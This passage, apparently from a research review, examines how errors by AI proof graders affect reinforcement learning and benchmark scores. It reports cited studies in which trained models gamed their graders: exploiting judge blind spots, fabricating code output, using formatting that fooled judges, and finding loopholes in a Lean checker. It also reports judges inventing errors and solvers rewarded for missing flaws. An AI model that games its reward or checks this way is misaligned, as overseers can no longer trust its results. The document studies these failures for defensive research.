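Even specialists who share a grading scale can struggle to place a proof near the boundary between two categories. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three referees reviewed each of 39 AI solutions to research problems. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or rejected, and some referees asked the editors where one category ended and the next began. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system scored six or seven out of ten, because some answers fell on the edge of "minor revisions".

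*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses these referee reports to test AI judges, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed. A judge's wrong verdict on this test is therefore unlikely to reflect a difference in standards. But the test leaves out borderline proofs, so it doesn't measure how a judge would handle them.

### Can a stronger model settle the disputes?

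In Grayzel's study, a panel of three inexpensive models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs, and a proof passed only if all three models passed it. The panel disagreed with the human grader on 121 proofs, accepting 45 that the human had failed and rejecting 76 that the human had passed. To examine the disagreements, Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, grade 40 of the disputed proofs without access to the earlier grades.

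| Type of dispute | Proofs re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with the AI panel | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passed, human failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Panel failed, human passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

With a sample of 40, we can't distinguish 45% agreement with the panel from the roughly 50% expected by chance. Even a lopsided result wouldn't have shown who was right, because GPT-5.5 may share the panel's weaknesses, such as filling in gaps without noticing, and so repeat the panel's mistakes. An independent check would require a human expert or a formal proof.

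Many of the disputes also depended on rules that a grader can't work out from mathematical skill alone. Grayzel reports that GPT-5.5 typically reconstructed the argument, accepted its outline and then based its decision on one technical point, such as whether an olympiad's rules allow a solution to cite a classical theorem without proving it.

The scoring scale also created some disputes. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 as the pass threshold, so a judge that rated a proof at 5 had to choose between 1 and 6. Of the 45 proofs that the panel wrongly accepted, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. GPT-5.5 used the same scale, and even when it and a human both failed a proof, its score of 0 or 1 differed from the human grade by 2.9 points on average.

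### Which disagreements are about rigour?

A disagreement can be a legitimate difference over rigour if both graders identify the missing step as true and routine and differ only on whether the writer had to include it. This can apply to the n/2 omission, a classical theorem used without proof, or the unstated convention about Lie groups that led Sun's step-by-step judge to reject a sound proof. Counting all of these disagreements as judge errors overstates the gap between judges and experts.

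A difference over rigour can't justify accepting a false claim that the argument needs, such as the claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, or rejecting a proof because the grader, human or model, doesn't know an existing theorem. A judge that passes the n/2 proof without noticing the gap may reach the same verdict as a lenient expert, but it hasn't applied a lenient standard. Only the judge's account of the errors can show whether it noticed the gap.

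Grayzel's figures give a rough idea of the proportions for one panel that had reference solutions. The panel accepted 45 of the 659 proofs that the humans failed, or about 7%. Thirteen of those, about 2% of the 659, had human grades of 3 or lower, too far below the threshold to count as borderline.

QEDBench's overall error rates don't separate wrongly accepted proofs that experts scored 0.75 from those they scored 0.5 or lower.

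## What do grading errors do to a training signal?

How much a judge's errors harm reinforcement learning depends partly on how often they occur, but more on whether they follow a pattern that the solver can learn to repeat.

### Comparing each proof with its group

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The solver writes a group of proofs for the same problem and the judge gives each one a reward. Each proof then gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

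advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of proofs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose the solver writes eight proofs and the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If two pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed proof −0.58. If six pass, each passed proof has an advantage of 0.58. A pass therefore counts three times as much on the harder problem, whether or not the proof deserved to pass. If all eight get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

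### What random errors do

Suppose the judge passes any flawed proof with probability a and fails any valid proof with probability r, whatever else the proof contains. A flawed proof then earns a reward of a on average, and a valid one earns 1 − r. The difference between them is

J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r.

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the proof, and negative for a judge that accepts flawed proofs more often than correct ones. It equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

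The table shows J for the error rates that Gonzalez and colleagues measured in QEDBench, and all its values are calculated from those rates. The last two columns show how large the gap between the advantages of valid and flawed proofs would be in a large group, as a percentage of the gap under a perfect judge.

| Judge | J | Half of the proofs valid | One in ten valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.53 | 56% | 32% |
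| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.52 | 56% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 0.50 | 53% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 54% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.33 | 41% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 33% | 16% |

The percentages differ from J because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On hard problems, a perfect judge gives the rare valid proof a very large advantage. An imperfect judge also passes many flawed proofs, so the valid one stands out much less. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal most on hard problems, where the solver has the most to learn.

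Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what this does over a whole training run. Let p be the share of the solver's answers to a problem that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong answers eventually disappear, and random errors affect only how long that takes. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. The rate is also zero when p = 1, because the solver never finds a valid proof for training to reinforce.

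Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming with randomly altered rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so grading errors that slow learning can also leave the final model worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect rewards. It reports that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 without errors but, with J = 0.3, scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

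Tolerance for grading errors also varies between models. In another study they cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Why repeatable errors are worse

The random model breaks down when the judge's errors depend on what a proof contains. Suppose a solver writes 16 invalid proofs of a hard problem. A perfect judge rejects them all, and the solver doesn't change. A judge with a = 0.38 passes about six. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.62¹⁶, or 99.95%. The update then favours whatever led the judge to pass an invalid proof. If only one proof passes, its advantage is 3.9.

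If a grader passed flawed proofs at random, the resulting training updates would point in different directions from one problem to the next and largely cancel out. The updates add up if those proofs share a feature, such as confidently asserting the hardest step instead of proving it.

Two judges with the same error rates can therefore have very different effects. Suppose a judge grades 50 valid proofs and 50 flawed ones. Of the flawed proofs, 19 have a kind of gap that it always misses and 31 have errors that it always catches, so its false acceptance rate is 19/50, or 0.38. If it also rejects 8.8% of valid proofs at random, its J is 0.53, the same as for GPT-5.2 Pro.

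However, a proof with the hidden gap always receives a reward of 1, while a valid proof receives 0.912 on average. Training first removes the 31 proofs with visible errors, so quality improves. After that, the judge accepts every remaining flawed proof, J falls to 1 − 1 − 0.088 = −0.088, and training favours proofs with the hidden gap over valid ones.

Without false rejections, valid proofs and flawed arguments that always pass would both earn 1, but their shares could still change. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several correct solutions earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. The calculation uses only the rewards, so on a problem where a flawed argument always passes and starts out more common than any valid one, it would replace the valid ones too.

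An error rate measured before training may therefore be too optimistic. QEDBench provides some evidence of this. Its pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro's J was at most 0.46 on proofs by GPT-5 Pro, one of the stronger solvers. J would be 0.25 if the judge wrongly rejected 5% of that solver's valid proofs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones.

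### Which errors slow learning and which redirect it?

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated these effects in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by having models add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade perfectly. They inserted chosen errors into the reward and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

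Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did false rejections that followed a pattern, even extreme ones. In one run, every answer in English received a reward of 0, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

False acceptances had worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report that when any answer with a certain harmless opening word earned full reward, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. When the word was associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

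The two habits had different effects because answers with the opening word still tended to contain good arithmetic, while the imitation code replaced the arithmetic altogether. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with many other trigger phrases. Common phrases that usually appeared in better-than-average answers led to a plateau, and those from worse-than-average answers led to collapse.

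False rejections are less dangerous than false acceptances, which a solver can learn to trigger with wrong proofs. A solver that learns to avoid false rejections still has to be right to earn the reward. If the judge is too strict, for example, the solver might learn to spell out every convention, which makes its proofs longer but not wrong.

The rule fails in both directions. If a judge rejects all valid answers in some subject, the solver can't find an answer the judge will accept, and learning stalls in that subject. Rejecting only some valid answers can also do lasting harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected some answers led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the errors were fixed.

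Conversely, false acceptances do little harm if the solver can't exploit them. In another study, incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

A grader with a lower error rate can also do more harm to training. Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that were close to the correct number, and accuracy plateaued. When they accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, the range of wrongly accepted answers halved but the results were worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

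A rising test score is weak evidence that the reward is sound. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards (J = 0) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on competition problems, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. The concern is broad because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

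### Training against AI judges

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI judge that made its own errors, whereas the researchers chose the errors in these arithmetic experiments. Qwen2.5 models were trained on school mathematics problems, and the judge, a small model that saw the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5.

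When trained against the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9%. It reached 72.9% when a program checked the final answers. A smaller model improved from 3.0% to 20.7% with the same judge, compared with 52.1% with the program. The judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell because the models had learned formatting that caused the judge to make grading errors.

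Limiting how the model could change during training helped. A KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model, brought the larger model to 55.5%. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward, brought it to 67.8%. Neither method changed the judge, so part of the damage came from how much training let the model exploit the judge's weaknesses. However, the judge was weak by current standards, and each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

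In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks were open questions in medicine and science, not mathematics, but the judges applied rubrics much as a proof grader does. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but gave no reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

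Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria for which the solver had newly earned credit but which all three panel members rejected, weighting each by its rubric value.

| Judge used for training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak judge increasingly taught the solver to earn credit it didn't deserve. The solver's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The medical experiment had the same result with solvers of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

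About a third of the undeserved credits were for content that the response only implied or left out. This resembles the silent repairs that AI judges make in proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge here, made such a repair in Naik and colleagues' olympiad example, so its good results with medical rubrics may not carry over to proofs.

A reliable judge can't fix a poor rubric either. After a model was trained with the strong medical judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when following the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer, since the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included and rarely penalised mistakes. A marking scheme that gives points for each expected step of a proof could have the same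 weakness if it doesn't deduct points for false claims.

The panel consisted of models, so it may share blind spots with the judges, and each setting had only one training run.

### What the training record can't reveal

A team that watches only the judge's rewards may not notice any of this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a record of every response, reward and update in a training run can't guarantee that the team will detect the judge's errors. The same judge could accept the same responses in two cases, one where they are all correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends on the judge's verdicts and not on whether the responses are correct, so both cases produce the same record.

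The result applies only to methods whose sole source of information about correctness is the judge. A mathematician or a better judge can still find errors by reading some of the accepted proofs, which supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues call this an audit.

Correctness can fall even as the acceptance rate rises. If a judge accepts 50 of 100 responses and 20% of those are wrong, 40 are correct. If it later accepts 90 and 60% of those are wrong, only 36 are correct. In a small simulation, correctness kept improving when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. In QEDBench, experts had failed 17% to 27% of the proofs that a judge passed, depending on the judge. The simulated thresholds don't apply directly to proofs, but error rates of that size among accepted proofs are clearly not negligible.

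Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The reward checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two but wrong about the rest. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the reward accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

They then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the errors they found to adjust each update. This made such errors less likely without slowing the immediate growth in acceptance. Correctness rose to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they achieved by checking every accepted answer. The task has one obvious shortcut, which a few checks reveal, whereas proofs can fail in many ways and take an expert much longer to check. The theory also assumes that the judge never rejects a correct response, which isn't true of any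 judge in QEDBench.

### Can we predict which flaw a solver will exploit?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a solver never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could identify the dangerous weaknesses before training. For each weakness, they multiplied how often the solver produced the relevant kind of response by how often the judge accepted it. The result, which they call exposure, is the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step.

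The researchers used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven AI judges in 36 main runs. They tracked 14 kinds of response that contain no real mathematics but sometimes pass. The original model almost never wrote these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they added examples of them at different rates to an earlier stage of training.

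The solver exploited a weakness in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone predicted the right weakness in 6 runs, and the solver's own habits alone predicted it in 2. The predictions also held in 6 further runs, each with only two kinds of response added. Exposure is a weaker predictor of later exploitation, because another weakness sometimes replaced the first once the solver had changed.

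A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept some of the empty responses.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original solver had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This is plausible because GRPO gives a passing response a larger advantage when few others in its group pass. Each undeserved reward on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. However, the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and no exploitation occurred in the three runs without added examples.

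### From short answers to long proofs

None of these experiments trained a solver to write long proofs. Three used mathematics, but only arithmetic or problems with a short final answer, while the others used code, digit replacement, medicine and science. The derivation of J and the example with 16 attempts depend only on the rewards, so they also apply to proofs. We can't tell from the experiments how easily a solver would find a repeatable way to fool a proof judge.

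Flawed proofs pass often enough to matter. In QEDBench, about 12% of all proofs were flawed but passed GPT-5.2 Pro's grading. In a training step with 256 proofs, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, that would mean about 31 undeserved rewards. In their main runs, the solver exploited no weakness with an exposure below 1.92 per step. But that figure is for a single kind of response, and the 31 proofs could contain many unrelated mistakes, each too rare for the solver to learn. Nobody appears to have measured exposure for each type of proof error.

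Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, while training with judges of 92% accuracy or more improved it. QEDBench's judges agreed with the experts on 74% to 83% of proofs. The comparison is rough, because the judges in the cited study graded answers against a reference, and the thresholds may be quite different for proofs.

Long proofs also make it harder to reward the right part of an answer. GRPO gives the whole proof a single advantage, so if a proof with one unjustified step passes, training reinforces that step along with the sound reasoning around it. By Egashira and colleagues' logic, training would tend to plateau if such steps usually appear in otherwise good proofs, and to collapse if they replace the main argument.

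Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a pass-or-fail reward could reinforce proofs that merely look rigorous, because it ignores partial understanding. With a pass threshold of 0.9, a nearly correct proof that deserves 0.75 and an irrelevant one that deserves 0 get the same reward. Using the full scale would separate them, but it wouldn't help when the judge fails to detect a gap in a proof.

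## What happened when models were trained on automated proof grades?

In the runs published so far, solvers trained on AI grades became much better at olympiad proofs, and human graders confirmed some of the results. The error rates in QEDBench suggest that a solver trained this way could still learn to write proofs that only look right, but none of these runs used university-level proofs like those in QEDBench.

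### How DeepSeek trained its judge

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs for them. Mathematical experts then gave each proof in a random sample a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The judge learned to predict these scores through reinforcement learning. If the expert's score was s and the judge's score was s′, the judge earned

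1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as it used the required format. A judge that gave 0.5 to a proof with an expert score of 0 therefore earned 0.5.

This reward didn't depend on the judge's reasons, so when a proof was flawed, the judge could list errors that didn't exist and still earn full reward by giving the right score. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts score a sample of the judge's written analyses, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. They multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earned little or nothing.

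On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so part of the rise may have come from the judge learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Because meta-verification reviews only what the judge reports, it is better at catching invented errors than missed ones and does little to prevent the judge from accepting flawed proofs.

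### A reward for admitting mistakes

When Shao and colleagues asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the judge could easily find flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (value of the self-assessment).

The self-assessment scores high when the solver's own score is close to the judge's and the meta-verification rating is good. If the judge gives a proof 0, the solver receives no reward if it rated the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it accurately explained what was wrong. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives up to 1.

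The incentive reverses when the judge is wrong. If the judge scores a fatally flawed proof 1, a solver that reports the flaw earns 0.76, while one that rates the proof perfect can earn 1. Training then rewards the solver for overlooking the same errors as the judge.

### Labelling proofs without human experts

DeepSeek trained the judge and the solver in turns. As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the judge needed new labelled proofs to learn from. At first, human experts labelled these with the help of the judge's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automated procedure replaced them:

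1. The judge analyses each proof several times.
2. The model then checks every analysis that reports an error several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm the error.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a valid error, it gets 1. The procedure discards unclear cases.

Repeating the analysis works well against random oversights. If a judge had an independent 38% chance of missing a flaw in each analysis, eight analyses would all miss it only 0.04% of the time. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with that flaw as correct, and the next judge learns from the wrong labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate.

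### Which DeepSeek results did experts check?

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate competition) | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google's Gemini Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
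| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national league | DeepSeek's own judge | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | DeepSeek's own judge | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The Putnam result is impressive, since the best human score that year was 90. But the solver used a lot of computation to achieve it, and the score doesn't measure how reliable a typical proof is. For each contest problem, the system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts graded only the highest-scoring proof.

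The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to write proofs that DeepSeek's judge scored highly and the other two models had not.

### QED-Nano, a much smaller solver

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a solver with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. The solver first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of about 4,300 olympiad problems. Then, during reinforcement learning with GRPO, it wrote 16 proofs per problem. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, graded each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote.

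The team used 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems to choose the judge and its prompt. They subtracted the average score for each problem before comparing the judge with the humans, so a judge that was always one point too generous would not be penalized. This suits GRPO, where such a constant shift cancels out. GPT-OSS-20B did best when told to follow the marking scheme strictly, with an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.57 for the worst of the five prompts.

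A second test used solutions to 60 of the training problems and treated Gemini 3 Pro's grades as correct. GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.19 points, compared with 1.16 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, so the team chose the smaller, faster model. Giving the smaller model a reference solution raised its error to 1.26. These are sizeable errors on a 7-point scale, and the averages don't show whether the errors follow a pattern that a solver could exploit.

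The table gives the results in percent. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks, while IMO-AnswerBench has known final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With added search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
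| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement before search came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added half a point, which could easily be chance. It added almost 12 points on ProofBench. But Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes used in training, so the solver may have learned what Gemini gives marks for.

IMO-AnswerBench is a more independent test because it scores final answers, which a lenient proof judge can't inflate. QED-Nano gained 10 points on it during reinforcement learning, although it hadn't trained on answer-only questions. This suggests that it learned some real mathematics from the AI grades. The evidence isn't conclusive, since QED-Nano is built on a Qwen model, and random rewards also improved an older Qwen model on problems with final answers.

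### What did the human check of QED-Nano find?

An experienced member of Qu and colleagues' team read 28 solutions by QED-Nano, two for each of 14 problems, one with added search and one without. The team found no clear evidence of reward hacking and reports that Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed with the human's on most problems and were occasionally slightly higher. The human evaluator's notes describe at least seven of the 28 scores as too high and none as too low.

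Sometimes the marking scheme was at fault. For one IMO problem about placing tiles on a grid, the scheme gave a point for restating the question in terms of permutations, which the evaluator thought too trivial for credit.

The only large disagreement was over a solution to IMO 2025 Problem 2, a geometry problem about two intersecting circles. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 and the human gave it 0. The solution used coordinates and pages of algebra. It used D for a point, then defined D as γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to γ² + Δ². Another formula was wrong, and the solution skipped long calculations by calling them straightforward.

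Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches. But training could still reinforce the habit if the training judge regularly gave such calculations full marks.

The check also has limits. It looked for proofs that fooled Gemini 3 Pro, while the training rewards came from GPT-OSS-20B. One large error in 28 solutions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 18%. For one long coordinate proof, the evaluator trusted the AI judge's verdict because the proof was so complex.

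*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model that learned to write and check proofs partly by imitating a DeepSeek model. A former IMO gold medallist graded its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems, except for Problem 2, the geometry problem discussed above. The team left that one to an AI judge because a human might struggle to verify every step of the coordinate calculation. The judge gave it full marks, so 7 of the model's 35 points depend on a grade that no human checked.

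### Official grades at the 2026 olympiad

A later Nvidia system provides the most independent human check. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver with 550 billion parameters, trained on 9,597 problems. Its reward largely followed DeepSeek's design but left out self-assessment. The reward rose quickly during training, as did GPT-5.5's grades for the solver's proofs on 133 other problems.

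For IMO 2026, the team combined this solver with the original model and a version that had learned only by imitation. Official IMO graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

It's unclear how much of this came from training on AI grades. When each version worked alone on 30 test problems, AI judges gave the original 162 of 210 points, the imitation version 165, and the version trained with reinforcement learning 180.

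The official grades also showed that different AI judges shared errors. The system's own judge and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both estimated a total of about 32 points. All of the excess over the official total came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. The two AI estimates had stayed close throughout the competition, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

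In a separate test, the three Nvidia models judged the same proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times. The jury gave the proof 0, and a counterexample refutes its main claim. Asking these models again wouldn't have revealed the error.

### Keeping the judge out of the training loop

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, used an AI judge to prepare the training data rather than to supply rewards. The judge therefore does not have to grade every attempt during training, and training can include problems that the solver never gets right.

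In one method, a model works on a problem while Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the first model's progress with a reference solution. When the first model gets stuck, the system deletes everything after the last useful step and inserts a hint. A smaller model then learns by imitating the repaired solutions.

On 45 olympiad problems, the small model averaged 1.15 points out of 7, compared with 0.97 when it imitated unedited solutions. AI judges graded these proofs with a method whose scores correlated at 0.80 with human grades on a sample of 90.

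The gain is modest, but the small model never receives the judge's score as a reward, so it can't adapt to the judge's weaknesses during training. Grading errors can still get into the data because Gemini filters the finished solutions.

### Why didn't grading errors do more damage?

In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, training on a flawed reward left hardly any correct answers. The olympiad results show that such a collapse isn't inevitable when AI judges grade proofs. Grading errors may still have hurt those results, but nobody repeated the training with expert grades to check. Failed runs are also less likely to be published.

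Starting conditions were probably better in the olympiad papers than in the digit-replacement experiment, where more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before the training began. That share was far lower for the judges in QEDBench, but the olympiad papers don't report it for their training judges.

Olympiad problems are also easier to grade by fixed rules. DeepSeek's instructions, for example, required the solver to prove any result it took from a paper. That rule prevents arguments about what a proof may cite, but it would make little sense in a doctoral qualifying exam.

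The judges used in training had better guidance than most of those in the benchmarks. DeepSeek trained its judge on expert grades and retrained it as the solver changed. QED-Nano's judge used marking schemes that listed mistakes as well as steps that earned points. For one problem, the scheme gave no credit for arguing that a sequence repeats because it is bounded, unless the solver also proved that the sequence is bounded. A rule like this stops a solver from earning points by asserting the hardest step without proof.

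A similar judge did much worse on university-level proofs without a marking scheme. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of QED-Nano's judge, accepted 61% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench, for which Kong and colleagues deliberately chose difficult proofs. Success with olympiad marking schemes is therefore weak evidence that the same judge could train a solver on graduate mathematics.

Finally, the human checks may have been too small to reveal moderate damage. Experts graded DeepSeek's solutions to 24 problems from three contests, and one evaluator read QED-Nano's solutions to 14. A repeatable flaw that affected one problem in 20 would have a 29% chance of not appearing in 24 problems and a 49% chance of not appearing in 14.

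### The missing comparison with expert grades

No published study appears to have compared a proof-writing model's reward with expert grades at several points during training. Moshkov and colleagues compared the reward with GPT-5.5's grades, which may contain the same errors as the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of stronger models for the comparison, but in medicine and science.

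A sudden jump in reward can sometimes reveal that a model is exploiting its grader. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model learning to write formal proofs in Lean whose pass rate shot up around step 80 because it had found loopholes in the checking program. The team added a stricter check and resumed training from that step, which largely stopped the exploitation. A solver that gradually learned to write more convincing flawed proofs might produce no such jump, and no program can recheck ordinary written proofs with the same certainty.

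Nobody appears to have published a run that used AI grades to train a solver on university-level or research proofs. Kong and colleagues came closest. They trained a judge of university-level proofs on about 2,000 expert annotations, but used it only to score other models.

Experts could make the missing comparison by grading 100 accepted proofs at each of five points in a training run. At the pace of QEDBench's graders, this would take about 375 hours, less than half the time that QEDBench took.

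## What do grading errors do to benchmark scores and rankings?

A benchmark measures a solver that has already been trained, so grading errors distort its score but don't change the solver. If we know the judge's error rates, we can calculate the experts' pass rate from the judge's. But these error rates vary between solvers, which makes the correction difficult and can also put solvers in the wrong order in a ranking.

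### Working backwards from the judge's pass rate

If experts pass a share q of the proofs, the judge's pass rate is p = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a. Solving for q gives

q = (p − a)/(1 − a − r).

For the 100 invented proofs in the first section, where a = 0.4, r = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the formula gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the experts' pass rate. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

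The denominator is J, Youden's index, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. If sampling error puts p off by 2 percentage points, the corrected rate is off by 2.2 points when J is 0.9, by 4 points when J is 0.5, and by almost 9 points when J is 0.23, as it was for Llama 4 Maverick in QEDBench. When a + r reaches 1, the judge passes valid and flawed proofs equally often. Its pass rate equals a regardless of the solver's quality, so no formula can recover q from it.

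### Correcting ProverBench

ProverBench, the proof-writing half of AdvancedMathBench, has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. All its scores come from an automated judge that Kong and colleagues trained on expert annotations. On 94 proofs held out from training, the judge accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones. Its false-acceptance rate is therefore a = 0.15 and its false-rejection rate is r = 0.206, which gives J = 1 − a − r = 0.644.

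The table shows the published scores and what the correction makes of them, in percent.

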